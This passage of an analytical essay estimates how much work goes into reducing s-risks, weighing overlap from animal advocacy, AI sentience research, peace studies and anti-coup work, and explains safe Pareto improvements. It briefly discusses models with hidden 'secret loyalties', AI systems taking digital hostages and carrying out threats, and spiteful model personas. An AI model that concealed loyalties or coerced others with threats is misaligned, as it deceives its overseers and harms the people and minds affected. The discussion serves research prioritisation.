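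The same doubt applies to cheaper substitutes for meat. If cultivated meat replaced farming because it tasted better and cost less, billions of animals would escape factory farms without any change in people's moral views. Stray Dog Institute's respondents spent 32% of their money on raising welfare standards, and Faunalytics puts the share for reducing consumption of animal products at 18%. Work on both aims may also change attitudes, but the campaigners don't measure that.

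Research on wild animals and invertebrates is closer to s-risks, because one s-risk is the spread of wildlife to other planets. People who have studied how to reduce suffering from hunger, disease and predators on Earth could at least explain what is at stake, and perhaps offer a remedy. DiGiovanni mentions vaccines and contraception for wild animals as examples.

Insects and digital minds both raise the question of how to treat enormous numbers of beings when nobody knows whether they can feel anything. Rethink Priorities works on both. It has compared the moral importance of different species, built a model for judging whether AI systems are conscious, and estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050. The methods clearly carry over in this case, because the same organisation has used them for both animals and AI.

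Some groups now study how AI will affect animals. For example, Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* lists a grant of $35,198 to Rethink Priorities for a project on AI and farmed animals, particularly fish and shrimp. The grant description concerns intensive farming, though, not astronomical suffering.

### Who works on AI sentience

Researchers on AI sentience study whether AI systems could have experiences, whether those experiences could be good or bad, and how people should treat such systems if so. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, is one of the few organisations that specialise in this. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a page from a charity-data company, lists a budget of around $300,000 for 2024, and Simplify's *Eleos AI Research*, a job listing, lists a size of one to ten people. Both sources are less reliable than audited accounts.

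Anthropic has done more on AI welfare than any other AI company. It employs Kyle Fish as a welfare researcher. In 2025 it let Eleos assess one of its models, discussed welfare in the documents it publishes with new models, and introduced what the newsletter calls a "bail button" for distressed behaviour. According to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, it still led the AI laboratories in 2026, when its interpretability team published research on internal states in Claude that work somewhat like emotions.

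Work on AI sentience is growing quickly from a low base. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced in 2025 that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had joined The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures in a consortium to fund research, career changes and applied projects. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* page says about $2.5m of vetted projects still lack funding, and *New Round of Digital Minds Funding Opportunities at Longview* (2026) opened another round. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) reports that two new organisations started and three training programmes took on fellows early that year. Outpaced's *A Starting Guide to Digital Minds* also describes rapid growth, but says the field lacks much of the infrastructure that older fields have.

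The table combines the few published sizes with guesses for everyone else.

| Organisation or group | Published size | Estimated FTE on AI sentience |
|---|---|---:|
| Eleos AI Research | About $300,000 in 2024; one to ten staff | 7 |
| Rethink Priorities | $825,000 expected for 2025, for a team that also compares causes | 4 |
| Anthropic | One welfare researcher, plus fellows and part of other teams' time | 5 |
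| NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, and Cambridge Digital Minds | – | 10 |
| Sentient Futures, PRISM, Conscium, AE Studio and Reciprocal Research | – | 14 |
| Other academics, fellows and grantees | – | 20 |
| Total | | 60 |

A range of 30 to 120 FTE seems fair. At about $100,000 each, 60 people cost $6m a year. The Astera Institute plans to spend over $600m in the next decade on research into how the brain produces conscious experience, which is ten times as much per year as everything in the table. Only a small part of this neuroscience is likely to affect how anyone treats AI systems, so counting all spending on consciousness would greatly inflate the total.

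### Why AI sentience deserves a higher weight than animal advocacy

Many s-risk scenarios involve digital minds, such as simulated beings or an enormous digital workforce. Persuading an AI company to take digital suffering seriously can address these risks more directly than animal advocacy, which relies on concern for animals spreading to digital minds. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and the habits they form now could shape later ones.

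The research could also show how hard it is to design digital workers that hardly suffer. DiGiovanni points out that if it is easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely to arise by default. If it is difficult, some developers may not make the effort. Eleos studies related questions. Its chief scientist offers to supervise research fellows, and the MATS page with that offer, *Dillon Plunkett*, lists work on how language models represent valence (how good or bad a state is). Finding out what makes a computation unpleasant would be a first step towards avoiding such computations.

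Work on AI sentience might fail to reduce suffering risks, and could increase them. Knowledge of what makes digital minds suffer would help someone who wanted to make them suffer. If an AI system cared about such minds, its enemies could threaten to harm them. Current work also deals mostly with current models, so a company might learn to let a distressed chatbot leave a conversation without learning anything about suffering in simulations on other planets.

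Other people doubt that the field deserves any attention. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's systems. Robert Long, a philosopher at Eleos, replied that the research Suleyman cited finds no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Some sympathetic people have developed doubts too. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* describes how its writer went to Eleos's conference expecting that digital minds might be a top priority, and came home better informed and more sceptical.

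Whether later AI systems will be conscious matters more for s-risks than whether today's chatbots are. The newsletter's editors surveyed 67 experts, who expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to grow rapidly once such minds existed. If they are right, a very large population may soon follow the first convincing case of a conscious AI, which favours doing some of the work early.

### The size of peace and security work

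Peace and security is by far the largest of these fields, although research makes up only a small part of it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had operating income of SEK 112.6m in 2025, or about $11.5m, and spent SEK 75.4m on staff. It had 84 employees in 2021, according to the page *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has 104 employees and took in NOK 154.5m in 2024, or about $14.4m, according to *INSTITUTT FOR FREDSFORSKNING STI*, a page on a company-data site.

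Foundations give more than such institutes spend. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) lists 2,162 grants from 330 foundations in 2017, worth $435.4m. Beasley (2022), in *Peace funding advocate urges more giving for Ukraine, other conflicts*, gives a figure of about $400m a year, barely 1% of philanthropy, so the total doesn't seem to have changed much.

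Governments spend much more again, but they have been cutting back. GPPi's *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis* (2025) found that donors' spending on peacebuilding and prevention fell by 12%, or $343m, between 2018 and 2023, which implies that they spent about $2.5bn in 2023. Robert Bosch Stiftung's 2025 presentation of the same study, under the same title, warns that total aid for peace and security in 2025 might be 34% below its average for 2021 to 2023.

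SIPRI and PRIO together receive about $140,000 per employee. At that rate, the foundations' $435.4m would pay for about 3,100 people, a crude but usable estimate of the field's size outside government. Few of these people do anything relevant to s-risks. In 2017 foundations gave $41.2m for transitional justice, which deals with crimes committed under earlier regimes or during wars, and $31.6m for international development. They gave only $2.7m for conflict resolution and $0.7m for peace negotiations. Those last two categories and the $48.1m for nuclear issues might be relevant, and together they make up about 12% of the total, or somewhat less if some grants appear under more than one heading. That suggests about 300 FTE studying how wars start and escalate or arranging talks between rival powers.

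### What the study of war could teach about AI conflict

Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that both sides want. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A can expect 50 units from fighting and B can expect 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than fighting.

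They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If A thinks its chance is 80%, it won't accept less than 70 units, but if B thinks A's chance is 50%, it won't give up more than 60. Each could try to correct the other by revealing its military plans, but it might lose its advantage by doing so, and both have a reason to bluff. A deal can also fail because one side expects to be stronger later and can't credibly promise not to demand more. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) made both explanations standard in political science, and DiGiovanni thinks they would apply to AI systems that bargain rationally.

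A conflict between AI systems could cause digital minds to suffer. A hostage-taker only needs to know that somebody else cares about the hostages, and may not hate them at all. An AI system might create hostages by copying software, whereas human hostage-takers have to capture people. It might then carry out its threat just to protect its reputation. 80,000 Hours lists war, hostage-taking and torture among the things that international cooperation would give people less reason to do.

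Bluffing and broken promises could also lead to conflict between AI systems, since neither depends on the fighters being human. AI systems may be able to solve some of these problems better than governments can, for example by letting each other inspect their code. But a system that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. AI systems could also still disagree about what counts as a fair split. If each was trained to insist on a different reasonable standard, they wouldn't reach a deal even with perfect information about each other.

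Most other findings about war probably won't apply to AI systems. Research on how to reintegrate former fighters, or on how ethnic hatred spreads, is about human beings. It might still help indirectly by preventing wars between the people who control AI systems.

Some diplomatic work aims at this directly. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* gave $100,000 in October 2026 to continue a series of talks on AI and nuclear weapons, and $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. The charity's wider programme received $10.8m in 2025, and Founders Pledge says it has become one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks. Longview also helped launch a $10m consortium for nuclear philanthropy in 2025, as it reports in *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF*.

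Even if the theory is useful, a good reason to keep the weight low is that the neglectedness formula counts the resources a problem receives now. Fearon's article is over 30 years old, and anyone who studies AI conflict can read it for free or nearly so. One more scholar of civil wars is unlikely to discover something as useful to AI researchers as what political scientists already know. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays people to work on the connection between conflict research and AI, already counts as AI safety.

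### Malevolent people in power

An s-risk could also come from a ruler who enjoys cruelty. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued for working on this in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) often occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually keen to gain power and unusually good at getting it. In the past such rulers eventually died or lost power, but advanced AI might let one stay in control indefinitely.

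Stable democracies make it harder for such people to take over. AI companies could help by protecting their models from theft and making sure that no single executive controls them. Forethought, a research group with a baseline budget of $4.1m and about 13 FTE for 2026, studies how someone could use AI to stage a coup (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). It wants companies to check their systems for secret loyalties, which would make a model serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Forethought also plans work on digital rights and space, so perhaps a third of its staff time counts towards this estimate. Adding other groups and academics brings the total to about 20 FTE, which is again a guess.

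Safeguards against coups have the big advantage that they don't require anyone to identify sadists in advance. They also stop people motivated by ordinary greed or ambition, which may be most of their value. But people with normal personalities can also cause extreme suffering. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter others. A ruler who sincerely believed this could punish enemies for a very long time and still pass any test for sadism. If he had won power legally, safeguards against coups wouldn't stop him either.

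### Do these fields make s-risks less neglected?

DiGiovanni accepts that overlap with other work can make s-risks less neglected in practice, but thinks some opportunities, especially in research on AI conflict, are unlikely to attract people with other goals. 80,000 Hours likewise expects only some of the work in the related fields it recommends to be among the best ways to reduce s-risks.

*Moral circle expansion* (2021), by Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez, makes a more optimistic case for work on animals, describing moral circle expansion as a promising strategy for influencing the far future. Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering has argued that expanding the moral circle might increase suffering instead. Even if Anthis and Paez are right, their claim is about what advocacy could achieve, and most of the current $310m pays for campaigns that someone trying to influence the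 far future might not have chosen.

There is little sign that s-risks have changed what people do in animal advocacy or peace research. The biggest aims in Stray Dog Institute's survey concern animals on farms today. SIPRI has written about the dangers civilian AI poses to international security. PRIO's *Director's outlook for 2026* says the institute will do more work on AI because of its possible effects on peace, inequality and conflict. Founders Pledge worries about disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. These are all good reasons to do the work, but none would lead anyone to study threats against digital minds.

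The connection to s-risks is stronger in work on AI sentience. Macroscopic, which also funds CLR and employs Althaus, helped to set up Longview's consortium, so concern about s-risks may well have influenced some of the funding. Sentient Futures and CaML's *The Compassion AI Ecosystem* maps organisations that try to prevent the suffering of animals or digital minds through AI. Their purpose is close to that of dedicated s-risk work, although an organisation can be included without caring about suffering on an astronomical scale. The connection is closest in work on malevolent actors, since Althaus and Baumann both came to it from the s-risk field. Baumann's time is already in the dedicated count, so it shouldn't be counted again.

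A field shouldn't get zero weight just because the people in it aren't motivated by s-risks. Their motives still matter, because people who don't have s-risks in mind will usually stop once they have dealt with their own problem. A diplomat who has averted a nuclear war has no reason to go on to work on surrogate goals. These fields therefore make s-risks somewhat less neglected, mainly through work on AI sentience and power grabs. The case is much weaker for the two fields where most of the people work.

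### Overlap weights for the three fields

These weights use the same method as the ones for AI safety.

| Kind of work | FTE in late 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Farmed-animal advocacy | 3,500 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Research on wild animals and invertebrates | 50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| AI sentience and welfare | 60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Causes of war and talks between rival powers | 300 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
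| Other peace and security work | 2,800 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Malevolent actors and seizures of power | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For farmed-animal advocacy, the central weight is 0.001, based on the assumptions that 2% of the work changes values in a way that could extend to digital minds and that this part is 5% as useful as dedicated work. The high weight is 0.01, with both figures set at 10%. The field is so large that even a weight of 0.01 makes it equivalent to 35 FTE of dedicated work, more than the 20 FTE now working on s-risks. A weight of 0.1 would mean that farmed-animal advocacy does as much against s-risks as 350 FTE of dedicated work.

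The weighted total is supposed to show how much work people are already doing on s-risks. If animal advocates accidentally increase s-risks, the problem gets bigger, but CLR still does as much work on it. Anyone who agrees with Vinding may prefer to give animal advocacy a negative weight, but it makes more sense to set the weight to zero and count the harm under scale.

Research on wild animals and invertebrates gets a weight of 0.05, assuming that half of it is relevant and that this half is a tenth as useful as dedicated work. Research on AI sentience gets 0.15, assuming that half of it is also relevant but 0.3 times as useful as dedicated work, because it deals with the minds that s-risk researchers worry about most. This is 150 times the weight for farmed-animal advocacy but half the weight for research on cooperation between AI systems, because concern for digital minds could backfire.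 The high weight of 0.5 would suit someone who expects AI companies to settle the treatment of digital minds within a few years and thinks early research could decide how.

In the central case, a fifth of the work on the causes of war is relevant, and that fifth is a tenth as useful as dedicated work. The high weight of 0.1 might suit someone who thinks a war between great powers over AI is the most likely way for an s-risk to start. The remaining peace and security workers get a central weight of zero because most of their work, however important, has no clear link to astronomical suffering.

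Work on malevolent actors gets a weight of 0.2, assuming that 40% of it is relevant to rulers who would cause extreme suffering and that this part is half as useful as dedicated work. Its low weight is above zero because safeguards against a permanent dictatorship seem less likely to backfire than attempts to change values. Some of these 20 people may also be among the 700 who work on AI misuse and governance. That group's weight is 0.01, so counting all 20 twice would add only 0.2 of a dedicated worker.

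## Combining the counts into one estimate

One formula brings the head counts and the overlap weights together:

weighted total = dedicated work + the sum over related fields of (size of field × overlap weight)

Each overlap weight is the relevant share of a field's work multiplied by the value of that share relative to dedicated work. For AI misuse and governance, the central weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the field's 700 FTE add 7 FTE to the total.

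An hour of alignment research can count as a full hour of AI safety work and also as a hundredth of an hour of s-risk work, because overlap weights don't divide a fixed amount of work between causes. Weighted totals for different problems therefore can't be added up to find how much work people do altogether. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* comes closer to dividing a fixed total, since it places each of 89 organisations in one or two cause areas to estimate how much of one funder's money went to each area.

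### Three totals in full-time equivalents

The table multiplies the central size of each field by its low, central and high weights.

| Work | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dedicated work | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| Cooperation and conflict between AI systems | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 |
| Malicious or spiteful behaviour | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 |
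| General alignment | 900 × 0 = 0 | 900 × 0.01 = 9 | 900 × 0.05 = 45 |
| Misuse and governance | 700 × 0 = 0 | 700 × 0.01 = 7 | 700 × 0.03 = 21 |
| Farmed-animal advocacy | 3,500 × 0 = 0 | 3,500 × 0.001 = 3.5 | 3,500 × 0.01 = 35 |
| Research on wild animals and invertebrates | 50 × 0 = 0 | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| AI sentience and welfare | 60 × 0 = 0 | 60 × 0.15 = 9 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 |
| Causes of war and talks between rival powers | 300 × 0 = 0 | 300 × 0.02 = 6 | 300 × 0.1 = 30 |
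| Other peace and security work | 2,800 × 0 = 0 | 2,800 × 0 = 0 | 2,800 × 0.002 = 5.6 |
| Malevolent actors and seizures of power | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Weighted total | 18.5 | 83 | 266.6 |

In the central case, dedicated work makes up about a quarter of the total. Most of the contribution from related work comes from small groups. The 170 people who work on AI cooperation, malicious models, AI sentience and malevolent actors add 35 FTE, while the other 8,250 people add 28.

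The table still double-counts the 5 FTE that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists for CLR, but at a weight of 0.01 this adds only 0.05 to the total.

The low and high totals each come from shifting every uncertain figure in the same direction, so they aren't the ends of a confidence interval. Shifting the figures together is partly realistic, because someone who doubts that ordinary work can affect the distant future will choose low weights for most fields. But a high value for alignment research is no reason to expect more independent s-risk researchers than the central count allows for. The extremes are therefore less likely than they would be if all the errors moved together.

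### The same sum in money

The estimate is very different when based on spending. The next table uses a cost of about $110,000 per FTE for AI cooperation, as at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and $515,000 for the rest of AI safety. These figures put AI safety spending at about $850m, between Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026. The other fields use the costs estimated earlier. Work on malevolent actors costs about $315,000 per FTE, as at Forethought, and research on wild animals is assumed to cost the same as dedicated work, $84,000.

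| Millions of dollars | Spending | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dedicated work | – | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Cooperation and conflict between AI systems | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Malicious or spiteful behaviour | 26 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| General alignment | 460 | 0 | 4.6 | 23.0 |
| Misuse and governance | 360 | 0 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Farmed-animal advocacy | 310 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
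| Research on wild animals and invertebrates | 4.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI sentience and welfare | 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Causes of war and talks between rival powers | 42 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Other peace and security work | 390 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Malevolent actors and seizures of power | 6.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Weighted total | – | 3.1 | 19.9 | 67.2 |

Including related work multiplies the dedicated total by about four in FTE but by about twelve in dollars, because the dollar total uses weights meant for people, not money. If an alignment researcher is worth 0.01 of a dedicated worker and costs six times as much, a dollar spent on alignment is worth about 0.0016 of a dollar spent on dedicated work.

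Correcting every weight in this way is the same as pricing the related contribution at the cost of dedicated work. In the central case, 63 × $84,000 is $5.3m, and adding the $1.7m of dedicated spending gives $7.0m. The low and high totals become $1.7m and $22.5m. These figures are more sensible than the ones in the table, but they add almost no information to the FTE totals. Anyone who publishes a weight should say whether it applies to people or to dollars.

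### The break-even weight

A related field contributes as much as all dedicated work when

size of field × weight = dedicated total

so the break-even weight is the dedicated total divided by the size of the field. Suppose dedicated work costs $3m a year and a related field costs $300m. The break-even weight is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At that weight the related field adds $3m and doubles the total to $6m. At 0.1% it adds only $0.3m, and at 10% it adds $30m, which makes the total eleven times the dedicated figure.

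An estimator could spend weeks going through accounts and find that dedicated spending was $4m, not $3m, which would add $1m to the total. Changing the weight from 1% to 2% would add $3m, and it's hard to imagine what evidence would show that either weight was wrong.

With 20 FTE of dedicated work, the break-even weight is 2.2% for general alignment and 0.6% for farmed-animal advocacy. It's 50% for AI cooperation, because only about 40 people work on it. No field reaches its break-even weight in the central case, but together the fields contribute three times as much as dedicated work. In the high case, general alignment and farmed-animal advocacy each contribute more than all 31 dedicated workers.

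The break-even weight also depends on how broadly one counts the related field. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI, a much looser count than the 1,690 FTE in the table. With 10,000 people, the break-even weight for AI safety would be 0.2% instead of 1.2%. If the extra people do nothing relevant to s-risks, the average weight would also have to fall, from about 2.2% to 0.4%.

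Uncertainty in the weights affects the total more than uncertainty in the counts. With the central weights, using the low and high counts for dedicated work, AI safety, farmed-animal advocacy and AI sentience gives totals from 65 to 114 FTE, a factor of less than two. With the central counts, using the low and high weights gives totals from 28 to 256 FTE, a factor of about nine.

The relevant share could be estimated better by drawing 200 alignment papers at random and asking several s-risk researchers which ones bear on s-risks. If the true share were 5%, the sample would usually give between 2% and 8%. That would be better than a guess, although the researchers might disagree about what counts, and published papers aren't all of the work. A larger sample wouldn't help estimate the relative value of the relevant papers, since there are no outcomes to measure it against.

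### Work that makes s-risks worse

So far every weight has been zero or positive, but work that increases s-risks could get a negative one.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example from ordinary alignment. Developers who fear that an AI system will drift from its intended goals might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, nobody could give approval, and the system could never adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats. The developers could have avoided this by making an exception for surrogate goals when it's impossible to consult a human. The example shows how a technique could make s-risks worse even if it works exactly as intended. It doesn't show that alignment research does more harm than good, since the same rule might prevent other disasters.

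Dedicated researchers face the same problem. In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that its own work on personas and bargaining could make s-risks worse, and says it is developing tools to check whether it does.

Negative weights can bring the total to zero or below. Without general alignment, the central total is 74 FTE. If the 900 alignment researchers had a weight of −0.082, they would contribute −74 and bring the total to zero. The neglectedness term would then require dividing by zero, and a slightly lower weight would make it negative. But the 20 dedicated workers and over 8,000 people in related fields would still be doing the same work, so a newcomer who wanted to study AI bargaining would find as many people already studying it as before.

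A net total shows whether all this work together raises or lowers the risk, which might interest a foundation that funds all of it. But an estimate of neglectedness should include only the positive contributions, since harm counts under scale. If some of the work is very harmful, reducing that harm might also be a better plan than hiring more s-risk researchers. For example, persuading developers to add one exception to a rule could do more good than another paper about the rule's consequences.

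Two estimators who both give a field a weight of zero may still disagree about it. One may think the field has no effect on s-risks, and the other may think it has large effects that could go either way. Both get the same total, but only the second has a reason to look into the field further.

### When one total misleads

The neglectedness formula uses the number of people already working on a problem as a sign of how many good opportunities remain. If AI safety doubled in size with the same mix of work, the central total would rise from 83 to 121 FTE, and s-risks would look 0.3 points less neglected on 80,000 Hours' scale. But if the newcomers all went into general alignment, they would take none of the opportunities in research on how AI systems bargain.

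Some related work leaves less for others to do. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic study malicious personas, they may answer questions that CLR would otherwise have tried to answer, so a count of the people working on that problem should include the researchers who do this.

General alignment often affects s-risk research in another way, by changing how much there is left to prevent. If better alignment halved the chance of a disastrous conflict between AI systems, research on preventing such conflicts would be worth about half as much, but that wouldn't mean someone had already done half of it. The formula accounts for this effect separately, as a change in the scale of the remaining problem.

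More AI safety staff could make s-risk research more valuable. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that many promising technical measures against s-risks go through the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. A company with a bigger safety team has more people who could put a proposal about bargaining into practice. The weighted total counts those people as having already taken some of the opportunities for s-risk research, but leaves out the new opportunities they create.

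When different kinds of work affect each other in such different ways, each opportunity needs its own count.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) leave no party worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. They address the problem that people often disagree about what would happen without a deal. If each side expects the other to back down, neither will accept a compromise.

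*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Choices | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
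| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the changed game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. But no outcome is worse for either player, and the crash is much less bad. They can both accept the change even if they still disagree about who would have swerved.

The extra payoffs come from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing. She would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for her. But if the players make binding agreements beforehand, she can concede and they can share the 8 units. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the changed game, this means that she concedes and he gives her 3 of the 8 units, keeping 5. If both dare, they choose at random between the original crash and the original outcome where both swerve, with odds that give each of them −2 on average.

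DiGiovanni suggests that two AI systems might bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Each side keeps its original demands, so they don't have to agree on what would be fair. But a party may demand more once it knows that failure will do less harm. The other side might then refuse to accept a simulated war as the fallback, and researchers are still trying to work out when both sides would agree to it.

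### How many people work on SPIs

*Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) announcement of an online course in August 2026, estimates that about 2.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) work on SPIs. This figure needs checking because CLR wants to recruit for this research and so has an interest in calling it neglected.

The estimate seems about right. Anthony DiGiovanni leads CLR's work on SPIs, and Caspar Oesterheld and Nathaniel Sauerberg study them as PhD students at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one of that year's eight summer fellows, Ching Lam Choi, also worked on SPIs, with Sauerberg as her mentor. If DiGiovanni works on SPIs full-time, the two students each spend half their time on them and the fellow adds eight weeks, the total is 2.15 FTE. The remaining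 third of an FTE could easily come from other researchers.

The published literature is small too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite four earlier works on SPIs, by six authors in total, including themselves. Research in the area includes *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), about commitments that others can check afterwards. Economists have written much more about promises to pay others or to destroy some of one's own gains, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld found no earlier work that used such promises to achieve SPIs.

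Not all of the 2.5 FTE is dedicated s-risk work. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who must choose which game two other people will play, and applies the idea to the design of rules and institutions in general. Sauerberg was a summer fellow at CLR, but he presented his work on SPIs in a seminar listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) page. A count by opportunity includes everyone who works on the question, whatever their reasons or employer.

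On 80,000 Hours' scale, an area with 2.5 FTE scores three points higher for neglectedness than one with the central total of 83. Even within CLR, the difference between projects is large. Its empirical team has four people, and related work on malicious models adds 10 FTE at the central weight, so about 14 FTE work on problems of that kind. Yet six of the eight fellows in 2026 joined the work on model personas. This may be reasonable, since CLR has more people who can supervise such projects, but a single figure for s-risks would hide how unevenly the fellows are distributed.

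A small count doesn't prove that more work is needed. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He worries that an early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a hasty commitment that rules them out. His agenda includes testing current models for this kind of mistake, studying when parties would accept SPIs, and preparing AI systems to help with the research. Split across these three tasks, 2.5 FTE is less than one full-time person for each. CLR says its limited capacity is holding the work back.

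Counting by opportunity can also mislead, because almost any topic looks neglected if it is described narrowly enough. SPIs in which players promise to destroy some of their own gains aren't a separate cause just because they may have only two specialists in the world. A reasonable test of whether two topics are separate is whether progress on one would leave the other's questions open. A new interpretability method would leave nearly all the questions about SPIs open, whereas a proof about one type of SPI might well answer a question about another. A count of 2.5 people working on SPIs should be combined with the benefit of SPIs alone, not the benefit of preventing every s-risk.

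### How to report the result

One possible estimate for late 2026 is that about 20 FTE work on s-risks by stated purpose, with a range of 11 to 31. Adding related work at the central weights gives about 80 FTE, with a range of roughly 20 to 270. About 2.5 FTE work on SPIs, whatever their stated purpose. Calling the 80 FTE figure "the number of people working on s-risks" would be misleading, because most of it comes from counting people who may never have heard of s-risks as tiny fractions of an FTE.

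The date matters because CLR planned to recruit for SPI research, and two or three hires would double the number of people working on it. The counting rule also matters, since the first two figures differ by a factor of four and neither is wrong.

Estimators should also publish the weights, ideally listing the relevant share and the relative value separately. A reader who thinks malicious behaviour deserves 0.05 instead of 0.2 can then subtract 7.5 FTE without redoing the rest. Readers also need the weights to compare estimates from different years, because raising only the weight for general alignment from 0.01 to 0.05 would increase the total from 83 to 119 FTE even if nobody had changed jobs.

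## What the estimate says about one more researcher or donation

A head count shows how much work people already do, but donors and job-seekers want to know what one more donation or researcher would add. That depends on how quickly returns diminish as a field grows. People usually take the best opportunities first, so newcomers to a large field tend to find worse ones. The s-risk field is so much smaller than the fields people compare it with that the exact rate of diminishing returns makes a big difference.

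### The logarithmic model

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that every doubling of resources brings the same benefit. Going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. As a formula:

benefit = k × ln(R) + a constant

One more unit of resources adds about k ÷ R to progress, where R is the amount of resources already in the field and k is larger in fields where progress is easier. The value of another researcher is therefore inversely proportional to the number already there.

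Cotton-Barratt argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) that fields containing many different problems should have roughly logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred, and solving any of them does the same amount of good. If researchers start with the easiest, the three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 months. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before to do the same amount of good.

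The argument holds only if the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and a problem's difficulty is not strongly linked to how much good solving it does. It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns when researchers always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing about which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns can diminish more slowly. In one of his simple models, with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of another unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems and a wider range of difficulties, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that the slower decline is realistic, because it comes from researchers running out of problems, and real fields usually find more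 questions as they grow.

It's fair to ask why problems should vary so much. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, which is about the effort people put into thinking rather than about whole fields, argues that the idea that people solve easy problems first largely assumes its conclusion.

### Evidence for the model

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, it should produce results at a steady rate. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. Cotton-Barratt, who made the same prediction before he came across Rescher's work, adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. He acknowledges that there may be other reasons for this besides the easiest drugs having been developed first.

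He also notes that manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage whenever production doubles, which fits the model given some further assumptions about how firms learn. His last example is that people's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of their consumption.

This is decent evidence that returns diminish in large, established fields with countable results, but the s-risk field is tiny and has no such results. Cotton-Barratt says the theory breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than the model predicts. He mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. However, the number of good contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

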